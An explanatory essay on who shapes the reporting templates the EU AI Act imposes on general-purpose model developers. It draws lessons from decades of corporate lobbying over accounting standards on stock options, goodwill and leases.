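# Who shapes the reporting templates that AI regulators impose on model developers

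## AI reporting templates and how financial reporting standards are made

A reporting template is a fixed list of items, often a form, that an AI developer must fill in for a regulator, customers or the public. Whoever writes the list decides much of what its readers learn about a model. The European Union introduced such templates in July 2025 for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks, and American lawmakers have begun to write their own reporting rules. Financial regulators have much longer experience. Companies must publish accounts that follow detailed standards, and for about half a century researchers have studied how companies lobby over what those standards require.

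Developers who fill in the main EU form, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, record how much computation they used to train a model, counted in floating point operations (single arithmetic steps, or FLOP). The wording of this field determines how precise a figure each recipient gets. The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises developers, gets the number to at least two significant figures, for example 2.4 × 10²⁵. National authorities get only the order of magnitude, for example 10²⁴. Downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, get no figure.

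The EU classifies models by training compute. According to the European Commission, compute above 10²³ FLOP indicates that a model is general-purpose, and above 10²⁵ the AI Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", which brings much heavier duties. If a national authority reads "10²⁵" on the form, the developer may have used 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations or about eight times as many. The true figure could even be 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, if the developer rounded to the nearest power of ten, and the form has no instruction on rounding. This may be precise enough for the authority, which mainly needs the form to check high-risk products that contain another company's model, since the Commission does the classifying. The lack of an exact figure is a bigger problem for a downstream company that retrains a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, that company takes on a developer's duties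 once its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, so it has to estimate the original figure or ask for it.

The legislators left most of this open. The *Annex XI* page on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that hosts the text of the Act, shows that developers must document "the computational resources used to train the model", with a count of floating point operations as an example. The annex does not mention significant figures. The people who drafted the form added the separate levels of detail for the AI Office and national authorities, which the Act does not set. The legislators left compute off the minimum list for downstream companies, as the institute's *Annex XII* page shows, but the drafters could have gone beyond the minimum. Even two significant figures may mislead if developers count differently. The Commission has the power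 to set a counting method, but where it has not used that power, each developer describes its own.

### The four EU documents and who receives them

Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act create the duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, all developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Annexes XI and XII list the minimum contents of the technical documentation and the information for downstream providers. Developers of open-source models must still publish the summary, but they are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, they must evaluate the model, assess and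 reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

Developers meet the reporting part of these duties mainly through four documents. Three come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The fourth, the public summary, has its own template from the Commission.

| Document | Legal basis | Models covered | Who receives it | When |
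|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | Article 53, Annexes XI and XII | All, except open-source models without systemic risk | AI Office and national authorities; downstream providers | On request for authorities; unprompted for downstream providers |
| Public summary of training content | Article 53 | All, including open-source | Anyone | By the day of release in the EU |
| Safety and Security Framework | Article 55 | Models with systemic risk | AI Office | Within five business days of the developer confirming it |
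| Model Report | Article 55 | Models with systemic risk | AI Office | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |

Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* has developers complete the Model Documentation Form before release and keep each version for ten years, but hand over items from it only when the AI Office asks. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only what is strictly necessary for the Office's tasks at the time. National authorities have to make their requests through the AI Office. Downstream providers get the part of the form meant for them without asking, and if they request more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the developer should normally answer within 14 days.

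Companies send the two safety documents to the AI Office without being asked. The Framework describes how a company manages systemic risk in general, and the Model Report applies this to a particular model and explains why the company considers the risk acceptable. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the Office unredacted access to both, except where national security law requires redactions to Model Reports. For their most capable models, companies must also update the report at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace the old one.

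Neither document appears in Article 55. The article requires companies to assess and reduce risk, but the only thing it explicitly requires them to report is serious incidents (Annex XI adds evaluation results to the technical documentation). The Code's drafters therefore had even more freedom here than with the compute field. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs say they assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would have to meet these duties, and warn that the 10²⁵ threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

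The duties bind developers whether or not they sign the Code, but signing changes how they prove that they comply. The European Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code. Other developers must report what they do instead and explain why it is adequate, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. The template for the training summary, by contrast, is mandatory for all developers, and the Commission can fine a company that publishes no summary up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

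Most large Western developers have signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, according to Khayat, a lawyer at UGGC Avocats. The Commission promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) also lists powers to demand information, access to models and recalls from that date.

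The American counterparts are less uniform. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It is similar enough to the EU's safety chapter that METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both. New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on large developers. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and the White House accord of September 2026 rests on voluntary commitments by AI companies.

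### Who makes accounting standards

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body with seven members, writes the rules for company accounts in the United States. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), part of the IFRS Foundation, does the same for much of the rest of the world. Such bodies are called standard setters.

In 1934, Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public authority that oversees the FASB, the power to set accounting standards, but the SEC has largely relied on private bodies to develop them. In a policy statement, the SEC (2003) reaffirmed that it recognises the FASB's standards as "generally accepted", which gives them their force under American securities law. The SEC kept the right to develop accounting principles itself, and the FASB has to work with that in mind. The EU arrangement is somewhat similar, since outside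 experts wrote the Code and the Commission decides how much weight to give it.

The preparer is the company that must produce a report, and a user is anyone who relies on the report to make a decision. In finance the typical user is an investor, and the FASB describes investors' views as critical at every stage of its work. In AI the preparer is the developer, while the user may be a regulator, a customer or a member of the public, and these users may want different things from the same form. For example, the AI Office and a downstream provider have different uses for a compute figure. Finance also has auditors, outside accounting firms that check whether a company's accounts follow the standards. The EU templates have no exact equivalent, although developers must attach any available reports from independent evaluators to the Model Report.

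### From agenda to later review

A standard begins when the board puts a problem on its agenda. Jiang, Wang and Wangerin (2018), in *How does the FASB make decisions?*, examined 211 FASB standards from 1973 to 2014 to record who most often brought issues to the board and why it took projects on or dropped them. *Lobbying FASB On Accounting For Investments*, by Schultz and Hollister, follows a single case, SFAS 115, which covers how companies value the bonds and shares they own. Banks generally carried bonds at roughly what they had paid, even after market prices had fallen. The SEC wanted market values because it thought old prices had helped hide the insolvency of American savings and loan institutions for so long. A committee of the accountants' professional body tried to tighten the rules first, but after receiving about 400 critical letters, it put off the question of valuation and urged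 the FASB to take it up.

The board's staff then study the problem. They may publish a discussion document that sets out the options without choosing between them, and the board debates the issue in open meetings, as MyEducator's *Development of Accounting Standards* explains. If enough members agree, the board publishes an exposure draft, a proposed standard that anyone can comment on.

The main fight over SFAS 115 came before the 1992 exposure draft. The FASB was about to propose that companies report the investments covered by the standard at market value and count every gain or loss as income, but one member changed their vote late and the proposal lost its majority. The Treasury Secretary and the head of the federal deposit insurer had also voiced concerns. After a failed attempt to include liabilities in the project, the board settled on a compromise with the banks. Companies could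 keep bonds at cost if they had the intent and ability to hold them until maturity. They had to report most other holdings at market value, but gains and losses on one large category of these were kept out of the income statement. A study that covered only what happened after the exposure draft would miss these concessions.

The board then receives comment letters, which it normally makes public. The FASB received 489 on this draft, of which Schultz and Hollister could use 483. Banks and their associations sent 297 of them. In total, 400 respondents opposed the draft and 37 supported it, but the opponents wanted different things. Nearly all the bankers opposed both the draft and market values. Among the accountants who took a position on both questions, 31% favoured market values but opposed the draft, apparently because they thought the FASB had not gone far enough. The bankers also answered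 few of the board's ten specific questions, which led Schultz and Hollister to suspect an organised campaign.

According to PwC's accounting podcast, the staff summarise the letters and the board reconsiders the proposal in public before its final vote. IASB members may also decide to publish a revised draft for a second round of comments, according to IAS Plus' *IASB due process*. The voting rule also affects opponents' influence, since they need to win over three members to block a standard under a 5–2 rule and four under a 4–3 rule. The SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting* reports that the FASB required a 5–2 majority at first, 4–3 from 1977, a supermajority again from 1991 in an attempt to slow down controversial standards, and 4–3 since 2002.

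Some years after a standard takes effect, the board may review how it has worked. The FASB uses these reviews to check whether a standard does what the board intended and to draw lessons for future projects. KPMG reports one such lesson from FASB chair Richard Jones, who said the lease accounting standard met its general objectives but the board had understated what it would cost companies to implement. The EU has a looser version of this step, since the European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years.

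### Hollowing out, and why accounting is the comparison

Companies that dislike a reporting duty may not need to get it repealed if they can change what they must report. Hollowing out means leaving a reporting duty in place while removing, narrowing or blurring the information the duty exists to provide. Drafters could do this to the compute field by deleting it, restricting it to fewer recipients, or accepting an order of magnitude where a user needs a precise figure. To show that the present field is hollow, one would need an earlier or fuller version to compare it with, and a user whose decision the missing detail could change.

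Accounting is a useful comparison mainly because so much of its rule-making is on record. The IFRS Foundation (2024) publishes comments on its website unless the writer has a good reason for confidentiality, and the FASB's *Rules of Procedure* provide for a public file. Researchers can therefore compare a draft with the final standard, see who asked for which change, and check how the board voted. They have done this for pensions, foreign currency, oil and gas, employee stock options and many other subjects. The incentives are also similar, since the companies that prepare accounts know best what a rule would reveal and pay most of the cost of complying with it. The comparison is far from perfect, partly because investors can read a company's accounts, whereas most of what developers send the AI Office stays confidential.

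## Identifying who gains, who loses and who understands the form

Before looking for influence over a template, an analyst needs to list the parties that had a reason to seek it and record what each stands to gain or lose, what it knows and how well organised it is. This works best one field at a time, because a group that contests one field strongly may not care about the next. The list should also include people who never responded to the consultation, since a field may be weak because those who needed it did not take part.

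Splitting knowledge into two entries helps because some groups can say what a company should disclose but could not tell whether its answer was true. Others could spot a bad answer but find out too late that someone is drafting a form.

### Why companies lobby over reporting rules

Reporting rules have economic consequences. If a new rule lowers a bank's reported profit, its managers may lose bonuses and its regulator may step in, even though the bank's assets have not changed. Yet accountants used to see themselves mainly as technicians who made neutral measurements of a company's true income, according to *The Politics of Accounting Standards* (Clarke, 1981).

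In *Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards*, the accounting historian Stephen Zeff (2025) describes 35 cases since the 1940s in which lobbyists, usually companies, trade associations or governments, pressed a standard setter not to issue a proposed standard. They typically objected to its alleged economic consequences and often made explicit or implied threats. In the United States, opponents have increasingly appealed to members of Congress. Zeff's definition of lobbying covers attempts to stop a standard, so it might not include a company that quietly got one term narrowed. The cases also don't show how common lobbying is, because they leave out standards that nobody fought.

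The same reasoning applies to AI templates. Reporting a high compute figure can subject a developer to heavier duties, and listing the books it trained on may give publishers evidence against it. For each field, we should ask how much someone would pay to change it.

### Thin political markets

*Thin Political Markets* (Ramanna, 2015) explains why companies so often get their way in these disputes. Ramanna, a business school professor, spent ten years studying how accounting rules are made in the United States, China, India and the European Union. Ramanna found that there are usually only five to 50 real experts in the world on any specific accounting issue, and that they tend to have the most money at stake. Ramanna calls rule-making a thin political market when it meets two conditions.

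The groups with a concentrated commercial interest also hold the relevant expertise, much of which comes from experience and has never been written down. Audit firms, for example, learn which rules are practicable by auditing companies. Accounting professors don't do that work, so they cannot fully replace the firms as a source of advice. A standard setter that needs this knowledge has to get it from people with a stake in the result.

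The second is that the public's interest is spread across many people who each have little at stake, and the subject is too obscure to attract attention. Politicians do not campaign on accounting rules and journalists rarely cover them, so the people who would normally speak for the public have little reason to get involved.

Ordinary regulatory capture is easier to counter than capture in a thin political market. Ramanna gives the example of a mining company that wants looser environmental standards. Each resident may care too little to organise against it, but the government can bring in scientists who have no stake in the mine, and the press may take up the story. In a thin political market, there are no experts without a stake, and the press is not interested.

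An industry may also influence its regulators without a corrupt bargain. In an interview with ProMarket, the Stigler Center's blog, Ramanna contrasts thin markets with the older idea that regulators favour an industry in return for money or a lucrative job. In thin markets, regulators rely on the industry's expertise and come to share its view of the problem, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. An investigator who checks only payments and job moves could miss this. Each group gets its way on the subjects it knows best, but none controls the whole system, so the pattern may be visible only by looking at each subject separately.

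However, a rule that suits companies is not proof of capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) repeats this warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. The companies may have been right that the original wording would not work. The list of parties shows where to look for undue influence, but does not prove there was any.

### The view that competing interests balance out

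Many economists expect rival lobbies to keep each other in check. *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) models the outcome as depending on how efficiently each group produces pressure, how many members it has, and the policy's deadweight cost, which is the value the policy destroys rather than transfers between groups. As this cost rises, the winners have less to gain and push less hard, while the losers push harder. In a related model by Sam Peltzman, summarised in *Interest Groups Antitrust Paradox*, legislators favour a group until the extra support they win from it no longer exceeds what they lose from everyone else.

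If this is right, drafters should not be able to keep very useful information off a form for long. The people who needed it would complain, and their complaints would grow with the size of the loss.

Ramanna accepts that competition usually works when a wide range of groups takes part, but in a thin market the losers do not. They may not know that a change in wording will hurt them, or they may be unable to argue the point in enough detail, so even a large combined loss produces hardly any pressure. Ramanna has suggested that for every fellow a standard setter takes from an audit firm, it should also hire a bright public policy graduate to ask sceptical questions, but concedes that this would not close the knowledge gap.

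The two views therefore differ mainly on whether the losers know enough to act. An analyst can check this by looking at whether anyone argued the other side in the consultation and, if so, whether they proposed a specific alternative or only asked for more transparency.

### Two fields compared

The method is easiest to see with two pieces of information that developers would rather control themselves: an itemised list of the copyrighted works in a model's training data, and the results of dangerous-capability tests. These tests measure whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

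| Field | Party | Stake | Knowledge | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of training data | Developers | Copyright claims, licence fees, trade secrets | Know what they collected | A few large companies |
| List of training data | Rights holders | Licence income, evidence for lawsuits | Know their works and the law, but not the datasets | Long-established associations |
| List of training data | People whose personal data developers used | Privacy | Little | Weak on this field |
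| Test results | Developers | Delayed releases, bad publicity, extra safety work | Know the model, the tests and how thoroughly they ran them | A few large companies |
| Test results | AI Office | Needs the results to supervise developers | Depends heavily on what developers report | A public authority, not a lobby |
| Test results | Outside evaluators and safety researchers | Access to models, public safety | Know the methods, but have limited access and time | Small non-profits and academic groups |
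| Test results | The public | Small chance of very large harm | Little | None on this field |

The dispute over training data was public. *Template for summary of training data*, a set of slides from the European AI Office dated January 2025, records that developers opposed naming individual works or web addresses and disclosing the exact composition of their data. Rights holders and non-profits wanted every source disclosed work by work. The Office said it would have developers disclose "the ingredients but not the secret recipe". According to the European Commission, under the final template developers list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, and smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A newspaper will probably appear on such a list but still cannot tell which of its articles the developer used, and a photographer with a little-visited website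 may never appear at all.

Rights holders objected within a week. Forty organisations, one of which represents more than five million creators, signed IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025). They complained that the Commission had largely ignored them and asked the European Parliament and the member states to intervene. The Parliament later took up much of their case in a resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026). The resolution says that transparency must include an itemised list of each protected work, and denies that information about other people's content is a trade secret. It also calls for courts to presume that a developer used a work if it failed to disclose its sources fully. The resolution does not change the template, but it shows a losing group increasing its pressure, much as Becker's model implies.

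Rights holders also had the advantage of a simple demand, because someone who has never trained a model can ask for a list of works.

Useful test results are much harder to specify. A low score may mean that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or that the testers made only a few attempts, gave it poor tools or left its safeguards switched on. To write a form field that separates these explanations, drafters need to know how such tests go wrong, and developers have the most experience of this. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods in many cases, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Since developers do much of the testing, they also help determine what counts as state of the art.

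Some users of this information are organised. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* lists the non-profit itself, AI safety experts, academics and civil society groups among the nearly 1,000 participants who helped develop the Code. But they have far fewer members than the rights holders' groups, and no income that depends on a particular field in the form. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names many established groups whose interests AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies, health care and education. These groups could become powerful opponents of AI developers, but most have more reason to lobby about jobs, liability and copyright than about how a developer tested whether its model could help with biological weapons.

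Ramanna's theory therefore predicts a public fight over training data, ending in a visible compromise that at least one side complains about. Test results should draw little outside protest, and the form's field for them should look complete while letting developers choose the tests and the level of detail. That would hollow out the requirement in a way that is harder to notice.

The prediction may not hold for test results, for two reasons. Developers send these results to the AI Office in confidence, so they have less to fear from detail than they would in a public document. AI may also have the disinterested experts that Ramanna could not find in accounting, because university researchers can test the models they can access. If the independent experts who drafted the Code kept demanding test fields over the developers' objections, that would be evidence against treating this part of the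 form as a thin market.

### Where AI differs from accounting

Several differences between accounting and AI affect how far the accounting evidence carries over.

Thousands of companies prepare accounts under the same standards, whereas the drafters of the Code's safety chapter had only a handful of developers in mind. The small number should strengthen industry influence, because a developer that is one of ten has a strong reason to lobby, while a company that is one of thousands is tempted to let the others pay for it. But ten rivals may want different things, which partly offsets this advantage. A developer that already publishes detailed test results loses little from a rule requiring them, and might welcome the burden on its competitors.

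AI templates also lack a user like the investor. Investors who distrust a company's accounts can pay less for its shares, which gives the company some reason to report well. Downstream providers can put similar pressure on a developer to explain how its model works, but the victim of a cyberattack carried out with the model is not a customer and can't. This should give developers more influence over the templates, especially the safety fields, although Ramanna's work suggests that investors are a weaker check on financial reporting than one might hope.

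The lack of an established AI audit profession probably helps developers more once a template is in use than while regulators are drafting it. Without settled auditing, developers have more room to give vague or flattering answers. But auditors do not reliably oppose the companies they check. In the dispute over goodwill, the premium that a buyer pays in a takeover, audit firms backed a rule that companies wanted. AI developers have no comparable profession to support them when regulators write the rules.

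AI attracts far more public attention than accounting, which should weaken industry influence if that attention reaches the wording of forms. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 American consultations related to AI, and excluded 10,452 as too short to be likely to contain much substance. Individuals wrote 8,327 of the excluded comments, so many people cared enough to write, but few gave regulators anything useful.

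Tran and colleagues then counted the sources cited in 2,664 longer comments. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments, but university comments contained 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of equal length, and those from civil society organisations 2.3 times as many. They found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. This is encouraging, but it does not refute Ramanna. Citations measure the use of published knowledge, and an engineer who explains that a test is impractical may have nothing to cite. Companies can also influence policy through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

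The fast pace of AI development favours the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that make an industry more prone to capture. An accounting board can spend years learning about leases, but the tests that drafters specify in an AI template may be out of date before the first reports arrive.

Finally, developers can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did, whereas listed companies must follow accounting standards. The drafters needed signatures for the Code to matter, so even an unspoken threat to stay out gave developers some leverage. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that industry participation shaped the Code to a significant extent and that the Code leaves developers considerable discretion. Refusing to sign does, however, bring closer scrutiny from the Commission.

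Comparing the two fields is also harder because developers can refuse the Code's test fields but not the training summary. If the test fields turn out weaker, the cause could be that they lack organised users or that the drafters needed developers to sign. One way to separate these explanations is to compare the safety chapter with the Code's copyright chapter, which is also voluntary but was closely watched by rights holders.

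## Learning from four financial reporting rules that were weakened or delayed

Four accounting disputes, over employee stock options, goodwill, leases and the market value of bank assets, let us compare a weak reporting rule with a fuller version. In each case companies fought a version of the rule that would have shown investors more, or exploited a gap in it. Standard setters later restored most of the information investors had lost on options and leases, but American listed companies still use the weaker goodwill rule, and American banks have kept much of what they won in 2009.

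### Employee stock options

An employee stock option gives an employee the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price, called the exercise price, some years after the grant. In the early 1990s, American companies measured most options by their intrinsic value, the amount by which the share price exceeded the exercise price on the day of the grant. Companies usually set the two prices equal, so they recorded no cost.

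FASB's *Accounting for Stock-Based Compensation* (1995) includes an example that shows the problem. A company's shares trade at $50, and it grants options to buy them at $50. The intrinsic value is $50 − $50 = $0. But the option is clearly worth something, because the holder gains if the share price rises and loses nothing if it falls. Its fair value, meaning the price that willing parties would agree on, can be estimated with the Black–Scholes formula:

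C = S·e^(−qT)·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

Here S is the share price, K the exercise price, T the option's expected life in years, r the interest rate and q the dividend yield. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The two inputs to N are d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r − q + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T, where σ is the volatility of the shares. The example uses a six-year life, an interest rate of 7.5%, a dividend yield of 2.5% and volatility of 30%. This makes d₁ about 0.78 and d₂ about 0.04, and the formula gives roughly $33.61 − $16.46 = $17.15 per option.

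The company in the example grants 900,000 of these options, and employees must stay for three years to keep them. It expects 3% of the employees to leave each year, so employees should keep about 821,000 options. At $17.15 each, these cost $14.1 million before tax, or $4.7 million a year over the three years. Under the intrinsic value method, the company would report a cost of zero.

In June 1993, the FASB proposed that companies deduct the fair value of options from their profits. When it announced the draft, the FASB (1993) called accounts that left out such costs "neither credible nor representationally faithful". Opponents had started objecting before the draft was published. According to the SEC Historical Society, the board had already received over 500 letters by then.

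Many companies argued that nobody could estimate the value of employee options reliably enough. Young companies said they relied on options to attract staff they could not afford to pay in cash. Some respondents predicted that the rule would make it more expensive to raise capital. The board replied that this would happen only if investors had wrongly believed that a company's options cost nothing, in which case those investors needed the information.

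The opponents had more success in Congress. In November 1993, Senator Lieberman's office (1993) called on the SEC to take the issue away from the FASB. The Senate passed a statement against the proposal, according to *Stock Options*, a report for members of Congress (Lyke and Shorter, 2005). Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, also urged the FASB to back off, which he later regretted.

In December 1994, the board gave in. Its final standard encouraged companies to use fair value but let them keep the old method if they showed in a footnote what their profit would have been under fair value. The FASB wrote that the dispute had come to threaten private standard setting itself, and that it chose disclosure "to bring closure to the divisive debate", though it still believed a footnote was not an adequate substitute for including the cost in the accounts. Two of the seven members dissented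 because they thought controversy was a bad reason to leave out a measurable cost. NCEO's *Companies Protest FASB Stock Option Proposal* (1995) reports that 400 companies petitioned against even the footnote in April 1995, arguing that no acceptable formula existed and that disclosure could harm them competitively.

Investors could still find the cost in the footnotes, but nearly all companies left it out of their headline profit. The dissenters also complained that the standard did not require the figure in quarterly summaries, so investors might have to wait for the annual accounts to see it.

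It is unclear how much harm this did. Lyke and Shorter cite a study by the consultancy Towers Perrin of 335 companies that chose to start deducting option costs in 2003. Their shares performed about as well as those of 900 large and medium-sized companies, which suggests that investors had already taken the footnotes into account. But the companies with the most to lose probably did not volunteer. The bank Bear Stearns estimated that deducting option costs would have cut the 2003 profits of companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index by 44%.

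Company behaviour is also some evidence that where the figure appeared mattered. In a 2005 Deloitte survey, 75% of senior executives said they had cut option grants or were doing so, just as the cost was about to move into reported profit. Some of this decline must have had other causes, since another survey found that the value of options had already fallen by nearly 60% between 2001 and 2004.

The corporate scandals of 2001 and 2002 reopened the question, because prominent investors and politicians blamed options for encouraging executives to inflate profits. The FASB started a new project in 2003. Opponents went back to Congress, and in July 2004 the House voted 312 to 111 for a bill that would have stopped the board from adopting its rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Accounting Reform After Enron*. The Senate did not pass the bill.

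In December 2004, the board made fair value compulsory. FASB's *Share-Based Payment* (2004) cites complaints from investors, the IASB's adoption of a similar rule that February, and about 750 public companies that had switched voluntarily or announced that they would. This time the SEC (2004) welcomed the standard on the day of its release, although it later gave many companies another six months to comply. The footnote probably also helped the board, because companies had been calculating the figure for almost a decade and so had a harder time arguing that they couldn't calculate it.

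### Goodwill

Goodwill is the part of a takeover price that exceeds the value of the target's identifiable assets minus its debts. If a buyer pays $100 million for a business with net assets worth $60 million, the goodwill is $40 million.

Before 2001, American companies could account for a takeover in two ways. Under the purchase method, the buyer recorded the goodwill and amortised it, or deducted it from profits in instalments. Goodwill of $40 million, spread over 20 years, would reduce profit by $2 million a year. Under pooling, the two companies combined their accounts at the old values, so there was no goodwill to deduct. Only some mergers qualified for pooling, and companies worked hard to meet the conditions. By one estimate, AT&T paid between $50 million and $500 million extra to qualify when it bought the computer maker NCR.

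In September 1999, the FASB proposed to abolish pooling and make all buyers amortise goodwill over at most 20 years. It acted partly because the SEC was worried about abuse. About 60% of the companies that commented opposed ending pooling, and many appealed to Congress. Both chambers held hearings in 2000. House members then introduced a bill to delay the change, and thirteen senators asked the board to take no conclusive action until Congress had reviewed the economic impact.

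Meanwhile, two groups that included investment banks, audit firms, Cisco and UPS proposed to the board that companies stop amortising goodwill and instead write it down only when it had lost value, which accountants call impairment. The board adopted this idea in a revised draft in February 2001 and in the final standard, SFAS 142, that June. A companion standard, SFAS 141, abolished pooling, so the board achieved its original aim but gave up the regular deduction.

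The new test relies on estimates that outsiders cannot check. A company assigns the goodwill to one or more of its divisions and later estimates what each division is worth. Under the 2001 standard, it had to look for a loss only if a division's value had fallen below its book value, the amount recorded in the accounts. Suppose a company assigns the $40 million of goodwill to a division that is worth $300 million but whose other net assets have a book value of $200 million. The division's book value is now $240 million. If the acquired business turns out to have no goodwill, the division is still worth $300 million, so the company records no loss and investors cannot tell from the accounts that the takeover failed.

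Ramanna's doctoral thesis, *The Implications of Unverifiable Fair-Value Accounting* (2007), which became a journal article in 2008, investigates how the standard came about. It tests whether companies that favoured pooling had ties to the politicians who pressed the FASB and, separately, whether companies supported the new test more strongly if it gave them more discretion.

For the first claim, Ramanna compared 43 members of Congress who had publicly pressed the board with the other members. The data covered campaign contributions from 102 companies and 21 industry associations that had commented on the 1999 draft. These contributions came through political action committees (PACs), which collect money for candidates. On average, companies and associations that supported pooling supplied 13.4% of the PAC money received by the 43 members and 8.9% of that received by the others.

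The gap remained after Ramanna controlled for ideology and finance committee membership. Members for whom this share was one standard deviation above the average were 29.5 percentage points more likely to press the board than those for whom it was one standard deviation below. Ramanna does not conclude that the money bought anyone's position on pooling, since companies build relationships with politicians over many years and tend to give to those who already agree with them.

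For the second claim, Ramanna sorted the companies that commented on the 2001 draft into three groups. About 28% wanted to keep amortisation, 38% supported the impairment test as drafted, and 34% wanted a version based more on book values, which was closest to the final standard. Ramanna then measured how much room each company would have to avoid write-downs. For example, a company with many large divisions has more choice about where to put goodwill, and a company with a high market value relative to its book value can hide losses more easily.

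The main model covered 115 companies and allowed for the fact that most companies did not comment. Companies with more and larger divisions were much more likely to favour the third version. A company one standard deviation above the average on this measure was 23.5 percentage points less likely to prefer amortisation to the third version than a company one standard deviation below. The same difference in relative market value reduced the probability by 12.5 points, although this result was not statistically significant in one of the smaller samples. Of the 31 companies that had defended pooling and commented again, 18 supported the third version and five wanted amortisation.

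Skinner (2008), in *Discussion of The implications of unverifiable fair-value accounting*, found the evidence on contributions interesting and novel but questioned the main conclusion, that companies sought the impairment test because it would help them manipulate their accounts. Skinner proposed a more benign explanation, and Ramanna had already considered several of this kind. Companies may have wanted to escape amortisation, which many people consider arbitrary, and honest managers could use their discretion to give investors better information.

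Ramanna answers that dislike of amortisation would not explain why companies with more discretion were more supportive. This is reasonable but not decisive, because companies with high market values and many divisions may also plan more takeovers, and so have more future amortisation to avoid. Ramanna controls for the goodwill they already had, but plans are much harder to observe. The evidence that political pressure contributed to the change is therefore stronger than the evidence that companies intended to abuse it. Studies of how companies later used the test can provide more evidence of their intentions.

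The companies' motive may not matter much to someone assessing a reporting rule. Whatever it was, the change replaced a deduction that companies could not avoid with an estimate that investors could not check.

The board has allowed private companies to amortise goodwill since 2014 but has never restored amortisation for listed companies. In 2017 it simplified the test, so the loss is now the amount by which a division's book value exceeds its total value. This is the same arithmetic that the third group of companies asked for in 2001. City A.M.'s *Goodwill hunting* reports that by about 2020, large write-downs at companies such as General Electric and Kraft Heinz had pushed goodwill to the top of the board's agenda. The board dropped the project in 2022, however.

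### Leases

A company that borrows money to buy an aircraft has to show the debt on its balance sheet. In the early 1970s, a company that leased the same aircraft for most of the aircraft's life could usually leave the lease off its balance sheet, although it had much the same obligation to pay. The FASB tried to separate leases that were really purchases from ordinary rentals. Companies that leased heavily objected, telling the board that reporting more debt could breach the limits in their loan agreements and make borrowing more expensive.

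The resulting standard, SFAS 13 of 1976, did not require companies to report all leases as debt. They had to do so only if a lease met at least one of four tests:

- ownership passes to the customer at the end
- the customer can buy the asset at a bargain price
- the lease covers at least 75% of the asset's useful life
- the present value of the minimum payments is at least 90% of the asset's fair value

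The present value of a payment is what it is worth today, given that money can earn interest in the meantime.

The last two tests gave companies exact limits to stay under. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and should last ten years. A customer leases it for seven years, which is 70% of its life, and ownership stays with the leasing company. At an interest rate of 8%, seven yearly payments of $1, each made at the end of the year, are worth $5.206 today. If the rent is $17,300 a year, the present value is $17,300 × 5.206, or about $90,070, which is just over the 90% limit, so the customer must report a debt of about $90,000. If the rent is $100 a year lower, at $17,200, the present value is about $89,550 and the customer reports no debt on its balance sheet.

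Companies could reduce the minimum payments without lowering the total they expected to pay, by making part of the rent depend on sales, which did not count towards the minimum. They could also pay an insurer to guarantee a leased machine's value at the end of the lease. The leasing company counted this guarantee in its own test but the customer did not, so the leasing company could treat the machine as sold while the customer treated it as rented, and the machine appeared on neither balance sheet.

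Companies still had to list their future rental payments in a footnote, but not the present value of those payments. Analysts estimated the debt with rules of thumb, such as multiplying the annual rent by eight. These estimates could be far off for a company with unusually long or short leases. In a 2005 report, which Congress had ordered after the collapse of the energy company Enron, the SEC estimated that American listed companies had about $1.25 trillion of future rental payments off their balance sheets. It recommended that the FASB reconsider the standard.

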